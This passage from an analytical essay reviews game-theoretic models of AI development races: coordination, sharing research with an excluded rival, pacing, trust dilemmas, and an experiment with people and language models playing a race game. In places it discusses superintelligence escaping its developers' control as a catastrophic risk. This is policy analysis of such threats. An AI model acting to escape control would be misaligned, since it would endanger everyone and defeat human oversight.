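Gan also considers what would happen if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately. All of them would work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead, and the contest for the prize would no longer reward speed. Each laboratory's research would advance the whole industry, raising the danger and bringing forward the profits for everyone in the same proportion. Each laboratory would therefore weigh danger against delay exactly as under the common rule, and all of them would slow to the coordinated pace without any limit on speed.

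Removing the contest would not be enough on its own. Laboratories with separate frontiers and no reward for arriving first would still ignore the danger they impose on others, and the chance of catastrophe would be 12 per cent instead of 6.

In practice, publication falls short of this ideal in three ways. First, a laboratory keeps its head start until it publishes. By our calculation from Gan's formula, a three-month head start over two otherwise equal rivals raises a laboratory's chance of winning the prize from 33 to about 39 per cent. Second, laboratories keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again. Third, foreign rivals can read what the laboratories publish.

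The third problem changes if D is part of the arrangement. Whether D publishes its own findings then matters more than whether it can see the consortium's. If only the consortium published, D could combine everything the consortium knew with its own private research and take the lead. Stafford and Trager's bargain is easier to police in this respect, because D is supposed to have no competing research to hide. But under that bargain D has to accept second place, which it would not have to do if both sides published everything.

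### What the White House accord leaves out

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is closer to a membership charter than to either of these arrangements. Each of the six companies promises internal controls that monitor its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have since agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

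Because the accord doesn't limit speed, the laboratories in Gan's model would offset part of any gain in safety by racing faster. If the audits led every laboratory to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, each would also raise the share it uses to build stronger models from 50 to 75 per cent, leaving none for customers. If the audits made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel about a quarter to a third of the benefit. Gan's model does not measure how well auditors work, so an audit that caught a dangerous system before release could achieve more than these figures imply.

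If one laboratory alone promised to go slowly and kept to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals would cut their spending on stronger models from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 per cent. This reduction is 27 per cent of what the rule would achieve if it applied to all three laboratories.

### What the consortium could offer D

If the consortium of A, B and C admitted D on terms like the accord's, D would accept audits but keep racing. The terms would reduce the pressure on both sides only if they covered how fast each side develops more capable systems.

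The consortium could instead let D use its models over the internet without explaining how they work. Stafford and Trager mention this as an alternative to sharing knowledge, but it seems to have the same weakness as a payment. The consortium could switch off the service at any time, and D would have learned little that helped it return to the race. D would have more reason to trust a bargain that gave it the knowledge.

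A promise of membership in five years has a similar flaw. If D stopped advancing while it waited, the consortium might be so far ahead by then that it no longer needed D's restraint. D would do better to ask for instalments, such as the consortium's findings from two years ago, released every few months for as long as D complied.

Export controls can also undermine the bargain by lengthening the consortium's lead. If the stakes are high and D would race from any distance, a long enough lead removes the consortium's reason to share. A consortium that secures a commanding lead before negotiating may therefore no longer want the deal. It might still want one, even from far ahead, if accidents in D's laboratories could do it serious harm. The model measures the gap in discoveries rather than months, so it can't show whether a lead of 12 or 24 months would be too long.

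### When sharing narrows the lead

Under Stafford and Trager's bargain, the gap stays constant only while D does no research. If D cheats, it starts from a better position because of the consortium's help, and in the previous section's model, a hostile laggard that has partly caught up may gamble.

In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a follower six months behind the leader advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. Diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress, a share that Gan derives from assumptions about the lead instead of measuring it. If the leader stops, the follower catches up in 12 months. Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months, and if the leader uses that time to pause for longer, the worldwide chance of catastrophe falls from 29 to 18 per cent. Sharing technology would increase diffusion and let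 the follower catch up sooner. We calculate that doubling diffusion would shorten the catch-up time by about a third, using a simplified version of the model in which the follower's own research runs at a constant speed.

But a consortium without an agreement can't slow down very much either. If the leading country slowed to the common rule's pace while its rival raced, the rival would overtake it after about 13.6 months. The slowest steady pace that would keep it ahead to the end leaves a 72 per cent chance of catastrophe, only slightly below the 80 per cent when both race. If both countries stopped for 24 months and continued their safety research, the chance would fall to 7 per cent. That figure assumes the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's programme. If it can't, the pause barely helps, and the chance is 79 per cent.

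Such a pause also becomes harder to maintain over time, because both countries keep adding chips. A secret programme launched two years into the pause would catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12. In Gan's main example, the two countries can sustain the agreement for about 19 months before the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to them. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months even at the start of the pause, and at the same monitoring cost the agreement is never worthwhile. Diffusion slows as a follower approaches the frontier, but research on its own chips does not. A consortium that wanted to reward D should therefore be more willing to give it old findings than new chips.

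The consortium could also share safety research. If the follower matched the leader's safety work for as long as both complied, the agreement in Gan's example would last about 25 months instead of 19. Cooperation would be safer, so both countries would have more to lose by breaking the agreement. In Gan's model, safety knowledge does not speed up the follower. In practice, safety and capability are harder to separate, since a method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. The consortium could still start with the safety work that helps D's capabilities least, and release its older capability findings only as inspectors confirmed that D had stopped its own dangerous research.

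## The case that shared danger can restrain both leader and laggard

Stafford and Trager's bargain works only if the leader hands something over. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of more capable systems so that safety research can catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when profit-seeking rivals would slow down without a government compelling them. In their model a disaster would end both firms' profits, so each has a selfish reason to hold back.

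### A safety threshold that keeps moving

At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. Safety research and public institutions also advance, at a steady speed *g* between 0 and 1. The safety threshold is the highest capability they can currently handle.

A disaster can happen at any moment while the frontier is above the threshold, but there is no risk at or below it. The hazard (the rate at which disasters occur) may rise as the frontier moves further ahead of safety. A pause does not remove an existing danger, because the risky systems are still there and the risk ends only when safety catches up.

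A firm's profit grows at rate α when its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at rate β when its rival's does. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Fudenberg and Koh are writing about companies, but think the results might also apply to the United States and China. They count only lost profits as the cost of a disaster, and note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

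### When racing, pacing or both are stable

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at a rate of 1, which is 2 from its own progress minus 1 from its rival's. If both move at the speed of safety, each firm's profit grows at 0.5. Racing therefore adds 0.5 to each firm's growth but exposes both to the hazard. If the hazard is below 0.5, the extra growth outweighs the danger, and two level firms race.

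Suppose that one firm is ahead and its rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, it gives up 1 in growth but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. The leader therefore gains by slowing down if the hazard is above 1.

The general cutoffs follow the same reasoning:

| Hazard | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only |
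| From (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing only |

If the hazard rises as the frontier moves further ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective" hazard instead. This is the constant hazard at which a race starting at the threshold would be worth as much to the firms as it is under the rising hazard.

In the middle region, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and a great deal depends on which expectation takes hold. Permanent pacing carries no risk at all. If both firms race at a constant hazard of 0.9, there is a 59 per cent chance of disaster within one unit of time, and disaster is certain eventually. (The time units are arbitrary.)

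Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because firms then give up less growth to match the speed of safety. For example, a constant hazard of 0.45 allows only racing when *g* is 0.5. If *g* rose to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and only pacing would remain. This result is more encouraging than that of Stafford and colleagues' model, in which safer technology could lead states to take more risk. The results differ because safety progress here raises the capability that firms can reach without danger, but does not change the danger beyond that point.

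Firms also have to begin pacing early enough. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and Fudenberg and Koh's discount rate of 3, we calculate that two firms that are level will stop and wait only if the frontier is less than about 0.06 above the threshold. Beyond that, the wait for safety to catch up would be so long and dangerous that both would rather race.

### Why only the leader slows down

Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind always races, while the leader may slow down and let it catch up. Once the two are level at the threshold, both advance only as fast as safety does.

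The follower's racing adds no risk at first, because the risk depends only on the frontier, the highest capability anyone has reached. Suppose the consortium has a capability of 10, which is the safety threshold, and D has 7. D can race through 8 and 9 without adding to the risk, since the consortium has already built systems that capable. D's speed affects the risk only once D reaches the frontier, and by then D has the same reason as the consortium to slow down.

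Fudenberg and Koh give both firms the same safety threshold, as if each had all of the other's safety research. This assumption explains most of the disagreement with Stafford and colleagues, whose laggard can cause a disaster with technology that the leader has already mastered. If the consortium kept its safety research to itself, D might lose control of a system that the consortium could handle. An exclusive bloc that relied on Fudenberg and Koh's model would therefore have good reason to publish its safety research, even if it published nothing else.

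Whether the leader slows down depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. In the example, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader is 0.1 ahead, at the threshold. If the leader races, its expected payoff is 0.345 for each unit of its current profit. If it slows down and the follower keeps racing after catching up, the leader gets 0.340, which is less than it would get by racing. If the follower also slows down after catching up, we calculate that the leader gets 0.370.

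A longer lead can make the leader less willing to slow down, which is a problem for anyone who wants to exclude a rival to buy time for safety. In the middle region, the benefit of slowing down comes mostly at the end, when the firms draw level and stop racing. A leader with a long lead would have to give up growth for longer before getting that benefit. We calculate that, at a constant hazard of 0.9, the leader slows down only if its lead is less than about 0.29, and otherwise races forever.

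Slowing the follower down doesn't make the leader more careful either. Fudenberg and Koh give both firms the same top speed, so we changed the model to represent an export control. Cutting the follower's top speed to three-quarters of the leader's reduces the longest lead at which the leader will slow down from 0.29 to 0.09. If the follower advances more slowly than safety does and never catches up, the leader slows down only when the hazard is above the upper cutoff. In this model, then, the technology has to be more dangerous before a consortium that has made itself impossible to catch will slow down.

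When the hazard is above the upper cutoff, a leader at the threshold slows down however long its lead. The disagreement with people who favour a long lead is therefore partly about how dangerous the technology is. Those people may also expect a government to care about more than profit, which would have a similar effect to a higher hazard.

### Capabilities that a rival cannot see

AI companies often have internal systems more capable than those they have released. Fudenberg and Koh model this by letting each firm see only its rival's deployed capabilities, which trail the internal ones by a fixed lag. The firms start with equal capabilities, and both keep to the speed of safety. If either sees that the other has gone faster, it races from then on.

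A firm that secretly races gains a lead during the lag before its rival can respond. If the lag is half a unit of time and safe development proceeds at half of full speed, the lead is 0.25. Both firms then race at the same top speed, so the cheat keeps that lead, and the extra profit from it, until a disaster happens.

The next table shows how long the lag can be before cheating becomes worthwhile, and the longest lead at which a leader will slow down when everything is visible. We calculated both from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, using the values above and a constant hazard.

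| Hazard | Longest lag that allows pacing | Longest lead at which the leader slows down |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 1 or more | Any | Any |

Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger is only just high enough to make pacing possible. It doesn't prevent pacing when the danger is very high, and openness can't produce pacing below the lower cutoff. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium in this version, whatever the length of the lag.

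Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing their internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. Two members of a consortium could probably agree to this more easily than a consortium and a rival it had shut out. In *Racing to Ruin*, which assumes that a firm that stops can never restart, they also find that the risk of ruin is higher when a firm learns late that its rival has stopped.

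The version with a lag assumes that an unreleased system is harmless. If a developer could lose control of a system during internal testing, hidden progress would be dangerous even before it gave anyone an advantage.

### When the leader pauses and the laggard might win

In one of the four cases in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the leader also pauses while the laggard races, but here the laggard's racing is dangerous. Two states each choose once between racing and pausing. A racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, while a pausing state that wins has no such risk. The paper calls a pause a moratorium, but a pausing state can still win, so in the mathematics pausing is more like running a slower programme with full precautions.

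If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

1/(1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ)),

where *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718 (not enmity) and σ measures technological uncertainty. When σ is small, even a modest lead makes victory nearly certain. Racing against a pausing rival has the same effect on a state's chances as 0.15 of extra capability. We calculated the laggard's chances with σ at 0.1.

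| Gap | Laggard's chance if both pause | Laggard's chance if only it races |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 2.9% |

Suppose a safe victory is worth 1, a rival's safe victory 0 and a loss of control −2. At a gap of 0.2, the laggard gets 0.12 by pausing. If it races and wins, it gets 0.55 on average (an 85 per cent chance of 1 and a 15 per cent chance of −2). It has a 38 per cent chance of winning, so racing is worth about 0.21. That is more than it gets by pausing, so it races.

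The leader pauses anyway. Pausing cuts its chance of winning from 88 to 62 per cent, but makes its own victory safe and raises its expected payoff from 0.45 to 0.51. If the harm from a loss of control were 4 instead of 2, the laggard's expected payoff from racing would be only 0.09, and both states would pause.

The paper's appendix gives formulas for the costs at which each state changes its decision. We used them to work out which of the four cases occurs at each gap, again with σ at 0.1 and the loser getting nothing. The names in brackets are the paper's.

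| Gap | Both race (Preemption) | Both race or both pause (Trust) | Leader pauses, laggard races (Subversion) | Both pause (Safe Harmony) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cost below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | Never | Above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | Never | Above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.35 | Never | 1.35 to 3.56 | Above 3.56 |
| 0.5 | Never | Never | 0 to 4.14 | Above 4.14 |

A long lead reduces the risk when the states fear a loss of control only moderately. If the harm from losing control is set at 1.5, two equally capable states both race, and the risk is 15 per cent. With a capability gap of 0.2, the leader pauses, so only a victory by the laggard is dangerous, and the risk falls to 5.7 per cent. At a gap of 0.5, it falls to 0.4 per cent. If the harm is set at 3, the comparison is less clear, because two equally capable states might trust each other and both pause, which would leave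 no risk.

The laggard is harder to deter at a gap of 0.5 than at 0.2. Racing multiplies its chance of winning by about four at the larger gap and by about three at the smaller one, and in this model racing has no downside for it unless it wins. A laggard that is far behind therefore still races, but it does little harm because it so rarely wins.

The model also includes the winner's advantage, which is how much worse a rival's safe victory is than one's own. Suppose the harm from a loss of control is 3, the gap is 0.2 and the loser can expect to keep 30 per cent of the value of winning. Both states then pause. If exclusion convinces both that the loser will get nothing, the laggard starts racing and the risk rises from zero to 5.7 per cent. If exclusion also widens the gap to 0.5, the risk is only 0.4 per cent. The outcome again depends on whether a policy that makes the rival more hostile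 also leaves it too far behind to compete.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* suggests that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. It cites open letters, summits and opinion polls since 2023. But the thresholds depend on how much a government fears losing control relative to how much it fears losing the race. If both fears have grown, the government may be no closer to pausing.

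### Why a shared disaster may deter nobody

David Tan reaches a much gloomier conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Tan compares what a competitor gets by deploying first with what it gets if its rival deploys first.

Suppose that a safe system is worth 40 to whoever deploys it first, deployment costs 10, and there is a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each competitor loses 200. (These figures are ours.) The first to deploy can expect to lose 18, because it gains an average of 32 from the system but spends 10 on deployment and loses an average of 40 to catastrophe. The other competitor runs the same risk and gets nothing from the system, so it can expect to lose 40. Each would therefore rather deploy first than let the other do so, even though it expects to lose by deploying.

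If the catastrophe causes a loss of 2,000 instead of 200, the first to deploy expects to lose 378 and the other 400. The difference is still 22, because the size of the catastrophe cancels out. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which a competitor deploys despite expecting a loss. In our example, that range runs from 12.5 to 62.5 when the catastrophe causes a loss of 200, and from 12.5 to 512.5 when it causes a loss of 2,000.

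This argument leaves out the possibility that neither competitor deploys, in which case both get zero, which is better than losing 18. A competitor that trusted its rival to wait would wait too, and a worse catastrophe would give it a stronger reason to. The size of the catastrophe cancels out only for a competitor that expects its rival to deploy anyway. Tan assumes this, on the grounds that the race is already under way and that acceleration is each side's default. The model therefore doesn't show that trust must fail, though it describes well what happens once it has.

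In Tan's model, fear of disaster can speed up a race when each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose the consortium believes that its own system has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and that D's has a 30 per cent chance. Letting D go first now gives the consortium an expected loss of 60 instead of 40. Even if its own system were worth nothing to it, the consortium would rather deploy first to stop D from deploying a more dangerous one. A larger catastrophe strengthens this motive. Tan expects that a limited AI accident might also speed up a race. Anthropic's view that Chinese laboratories are less careful than American ones is the kind of belief that would have this effect, whether or not it is correct.

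A long lead can help if the leader can verify that its rival will be unable to deploy for a long time. Tan expects such a leader to stop worrying about being overtaken and wait until deployment is worthwhile. But a laggard that can see the leader is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with an agreement to share the prize. In our example, the suicide region disappears if the loser is sure of receiving about 44 per cent of the system's value. A consortium formed to keep the technology from D would find it hard to promise D such a share.

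### A race as a problem of trust

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify a race are reasons to avoid one. People who favor racing usually assume that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about survival. If so, a rival has good reason to attack the project before it is finished. A system that could defeat any army would also be a mortal danger to its owner if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, it could give the few people in charge of it power over their own country.

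They also identify a dilemma relevant to excluding a rival. If the rival can steal the leader's research, the lead won't last. If it can't, it may see military action as its only way to avoid defeat.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. This is a trust dilemma, like the plumbers' choice when an explosion would cost each firm $420,000. When an explosion would cost each firm only $100,000, the plumbers faced a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm skips the tests whatever it expects the other to do.

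With these payoffs, we calculate that a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. Katzke and Futerman argue on similar grounds that inspections need not be perfect, since the trust required falls as mutual restraint becomes more attractive relative to a mutual race. However, our result depends heavily on the payoff of 10 for mutual restraint. If that payoff were only 3, each state would need to be at least 50 per cent confident that the other would hold back.

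Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a condition that distinguishes the two kinds of race. Suppose that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 80 per cent. If being first is worth 100 more than being second, accelerating alone gains the country 30. Both countries will accelerate, whatever the other does, if the harm each expects from the danger of acceleration is less than 30. If the harm is greater, both can hold back, provided each trusts the other to do so.

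Mutual acceleration is an equilibrium in both cases, because the danger cancels out as it does in Tan's model. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger does not cancel out when one firm is ahead, because the leader alone determines the frontier and can lower the risk by slowing down. When two firms are level, neither can do this alone, because the frontier keeps advancing as long as the other races. This ability to lower the risk is an advantage of having a lead, though a leader does not always want to use it.

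Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds and can end in any of them. Each country can then punish the other for cheating by accelerating for the rest of the race. The threat works best when the race is likely to continue and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. It weakens as the final breakthrough becomes more likely in the next round, which is when a consortium would most want D to be careful.

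### If a state values victory more than it fears the risk

Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example of a state that builds superintelligence despite knowing the danger. In their example, the United States believes there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds the system, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It decides to build because it regards a Chinese victory as no better than losing control.

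In this example, the United States would hold back under an agreement if inspections reduced the chance of a Chinese system from 20 per cent to below 10. If its own system had only a 1 per cent chance of escaping control, inspections would have to bring the chance of a Chinese one below 1 per cent. So the safer a state believes its own technology is, the more effective inspections must be before it will stop.

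The example leaves out the benefits of winning, which could make restraint harder. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post from August 2026, includes them. If a disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, a state that trusts its rival to pause will also pause if the chance of disaster is above 10 per cent. If victory is as good as a disaster is bad, the state will pause only if that chance is above 50 per cent. A commenter on the post suggested that some people may value victory that highly. For example, a leader who expected superintelligence to cure ageing might see a choice between a very long life and certain death. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner gains so much, but a government acts on its own estimate of the gain.

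In the post's model, the 10 per cent threshold does not depend on how bad losing would be, because a state whose rival has paused is in no danger of losing. Hostility does affect how much a state must trust its rival before it will pause. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20 per cent and a disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good. If defeat is as bad as victory is good, we calculate that a state will pause when it is at least 44 per cent confident that its rival will. If defeat is three times as bad, it must be at least 62 per cent confident. Exclusion could therefore increase the trust D needs while giving D less reason to trust the consortium.

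## Whether a competitor that falls behind gives up or gambles

If D gave up once it had fallen far enough behind, the consortium would not need a bargain or D's trust. If D took bigger risks instead, a longer lead could make everyone less safe. Economists have theories that predict each response.

The prediction that laggards give up comes from work on patent races, in which firms spend money on research and the first to make a discovery gets the patent. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader tries harder than the follower, and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), the follower competes vigorously if it can jump ahead, but should drop out if the leader can make sure of staying in front until the end, however small the head start.

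*Leading-effect, risk-taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* tests tournament theory's prediction that contestants who are behind in the final stage may take more risk because they have "nothing to lose".

Both predictions can be right, because patent-race models describe how much a firm spends and tournament models describe how much risk a contestant takes. D could halve its research budget and also skip most of its safety tests. A government that no longer expected to win might even see safety research as the easiest thing to cut. D losing hope of winning therefore makes the world safer only if D stops building dangerous systems.

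### How a decisive contest changes the choice

Decisiveness is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. In one of the examples in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh give each of two AI firms a share of a prize that depends on the gap between them. A firm that is Δ behind gets

1/(1 + exp(γΔ)),

where exp(*x*) is 2.718 raised to the power *x*, and γ measures decisiveness. If γ is zero, the firms split the prize equally whatever they do. If γ is very large, a tiny lead wins nearly everything.

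We used this formula to compare steady work with a gamble. Steady work moves a firm forward by 0.1. The gamble has a 5 per cent chance of moving it forward by 2 and otherwise does nothing, so it produces the same average progress. The laggard starts one unit behind, and the last three columns show how many percentage points of the prize each choice adds. (In the paper, better technology also enlarges the prize, which we left out.)

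| γ | Laggard's share at the start | Steady work, if level | Steady work, if one unit behind | Gamble, if one unit behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 27% | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 12% | 5.0 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 5% | 7.4 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 0.2% | 14.6 | 0.2 | 5.0 |

When the contest is not very decisive, the laggard has no particular reason to gamble. As decisiveness (γ) rises, steady work becomes more valuable to competitors that are level, but its value to the laggard peaks at a γ of about 1.5 and then falls. Small improvements are then nearly useless because they still leave the laggard behind. The gamble keeps gaining value because it is the laggard's only way to get ahead.

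The laggard's choice also depends on how far behind it is. If γ is 3 and the laggard is three units behind instead of one, the same gamble adds only 0.2 points instead of 4.5, because even a successful leap leaves it behind, so it would do best to save its money. In a decisive contest, then, a laggard gambles if one lucky break would put it ahead and otherwise gives up. Patent-race theory predicts that the follower will drop out when the contest is decisive and nobody can leap.

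Fudenberg and Koh's model contains no such gamble. Each firm advances at a fixed speed until it stops for good, and the danger depends only on how far the most advanced firm has gone. They show that the firm that goes furthest must spend an amount of time developing that lies between a floor and a ceiling. Using the values in one of their illustrations, we calculate that raising γ from 0 to 4 raises the ceiling from 1.0 to 6.1, because rivals that are level have more to gain from a small lead. The floor rises from 1.0 when γ is 0 to 1.9 when γ is 1, then falls to 1.2 when γ is 4.

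They call the rise encouragement and the fall discouragement, and attribute the fall to a laggard having almost no share to gain. But the floor applies to a firm whose rival has made no progress, so it also reflects how little reason a leader has to extend its lead when it has already won nearly everything.

Once γ exceeds about 1.8, the firms stop at different times in the calculated equilibrium, and both stop below the ceiling. In this model, one firm's early exit makes the race safer because the other then stops sooner than two evenly matched firms might have. A real firm that falls behind may have options besides continuing or stopping.

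### The race game and its simulated players

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a game in which competitors do have another choice. Each player can develop AI safely, or unsafely but faster. A player that always chooses the unsafe option has a probability *q* of a setback that wipes out its gains, and a player that chooses it half the time has a probability of *q*/2.

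The game's simulated players tend to copy whichever strategies earn more. Suppose that the final prize is much larger than any profit along the way, and that unsafe development is *v* times as fast. Two safe players each get half the prize. Two unsafe players also split it, but they finish *v* times sooner and lose their winnings with probability *q*. Both players do better if both are safe when (1 − *q*)*v* is less than 1. If *v* is 1.5, *q* must be above 33 per cent.

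Safe play spreads only if the risk is much higher. If a player thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, it expects safe play to earn a quarter of the prize on average (half against a safe rival, nothing against an unsafe one). Unsafe play earns (1 − *q*)*v* against a safe rival and half that against an unsafe one, so safe play does better only if *q* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*), or 78 per cent in this case. When the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent, unsafe play takes over even though everyone would be better off if all played safe. Han and colleagues report that the results also hold when several competitors share the damage from a setback.

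Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, varied who competes with whom. The results barely changed when every player had the same number of rivals, but unsafe play fell under almost all conditions when a few players had many more connections than the rest. They suggest that regulators could influence a whole field by focusing on a well-chosen minority. A consortium with many partners might have similar influence, though presumably least over a rival it had cut ties with.

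None of these simulated players chooses based on who is ahead. Some always make the same choice, and others copy their rival's last move. The simulations can therefore explain how unsafe behavior spreads, but not whether falling behind causes it.

### An experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han had people play a version of the game online, each as a company in a technological race. Their main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, which took them one step forward, and an unsafe move, which took them one and a half. They could see each other's previous moves and progress. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

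The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them. A winner then risked a setback in which they would lose everything they had earned in the race. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60 per cent group who had chosen unsafe moves half the time faced a risk of 30 per cent.

The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but the rate of unsafe moves was 56 per cent in both groups. They also expected a person's general taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe moves, but it did not. They later added the 10 per cent group, which chose unsafe moves 64 per cent of the time.

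Their evolutionary model does not explain these rates very well. At its reference setting, it predicts unsafe play of about 99, 98 and 2 per cent at the three levels of risk. To fit the data more closely, Fernández Domingos and Han had to assume that success has very little influence on what people copy. We calculate from the fitted value that a player comparing its strategy with one that earned 50 points more would switch only 62 per cent of the time.

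### Whether falling behind made people less safe

The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions. The researchers did this analysis after their registered predictions failed.

The most robust predictor in their main analysis was the rival's previous move. In one full version of the statistical model, a player who would otherwise choose the unsafe move half the time would choose it about 65 per cent of the time after seeing the rival do so. Being one step behind had a smaller association, raising 50 per cent to about 57. (Both conversions are ours, and apply when the player's own last move was safe. The one for position also assumes that the rival's was.)

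The association with position was statistically significant in that version (*p* = 0.048), which also included the player's first move, but not in an otherwise identical version without the first move (*p* = 0.113). In the type of model the researchers had registered in advance, the *p*-values for position (0.064) and the rival's last move (0.057) were both just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

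The direction of the association with position also varies. When we add up the coefficients for players whose own last move was unsafe, being ahead is associated with slightly more unsafe play. The same is true in simpler versions of the model that estimate a single effect of position for all players.

The game makes it hard to tell whether a player who takes a risk after falling further behind is copying the rival, trying to catch up, or doing both. A player loses ground only in a round when the rival moves unsafely and the player moves safely, so a player who has just lost ground has also just seen the rival take a risk.

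A player who had given up would also have reason to choose the unsafe move. It earned 1.4 points more than the safe move in every round, whatever the rival did, and only winners and tied players faced a setback, so a player certain of losing could choose it without risk. In the 90 per cent group, losing could even be better than tying. Two players who always chose the unsafe move over nine rounds would each expect 6.8 points. If one of them had played safe in the first round only, that player would have finished half a step behind and kept 16.6 points.

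The title therefore claims more than the evidence supports. The data are consistent with trailing players taking more risks in some situations, but they do not show that falling behind causes unsafe play. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the associations as causal. The finding about copying is stronger, though also exploratory.

Because unsafe moves endangered only the player who made them, the experiment also cannot show whether a trailing player would endanger everybody.

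### Language models as players

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same game to language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Over the first five rounds of two-player races, the models' average rate of unsafe moves ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for one of Google's Gemini models. The average for people was 56 per cent.

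In races among three to five copies of the same model, GPT-5-nano seemed to take more risks when it was behind, as the theory of gambling predicts. It chose the unsafe move in 20 per cent of decisions when leading and 33 per cent when last. But the pattern reversed when the instructions described the company's executive as more willing to take risks.

| Executive's attitude to risk | GPT-5-nano, leading | GPT-5-nano, last |
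|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 20% | 33% |
| Cautious | 6% | 12% |
| Moderate | 41% | 33% |
| Risk-seeking | 63% | 50% |

Unsafe moves are faster, so a player inclined to make them is more likely to be in the lead. Pham and colleagues therefore do not conclude that leading caused the model to make more unsafe moves. The same problem affects the human data, in which winners chose unsafe moves 16 percentage points more often than losers. An experimenter could avoid it by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

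Position made little difference to how GPT-5.4-nano, another small OpenAI model, played. When the instructions didn't describe the executive, it chose the unsafe move 84 per cent of the time when leading and 87 per cent when last. The wording of that description mattered far more. Changing the executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points across the models that Pham and colleagues tested this way.

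It is also unclear how well the models tracked the state of the race. When Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but correctly predicted how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. A model that fails to track its position in the race can't be responding to it, so these results are weak evidence about how people or governments behave when they fall behind.

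### Effort in other contests

Laboratory experiments on patent races give some support to the idea that competitors who fall behind try less. Kassab and Xie (2025) gave some players a head start and found that average effort was highest among tied players, lower among leaders and lowest among followers. Players who started behind were also less likely to win.

An earlier test by Zizzo, *Racing with uncertainty*, found only limited support for Harris and Vickers's model. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind. Even when the gap widened, the race did not come close to becoming a monopoly.

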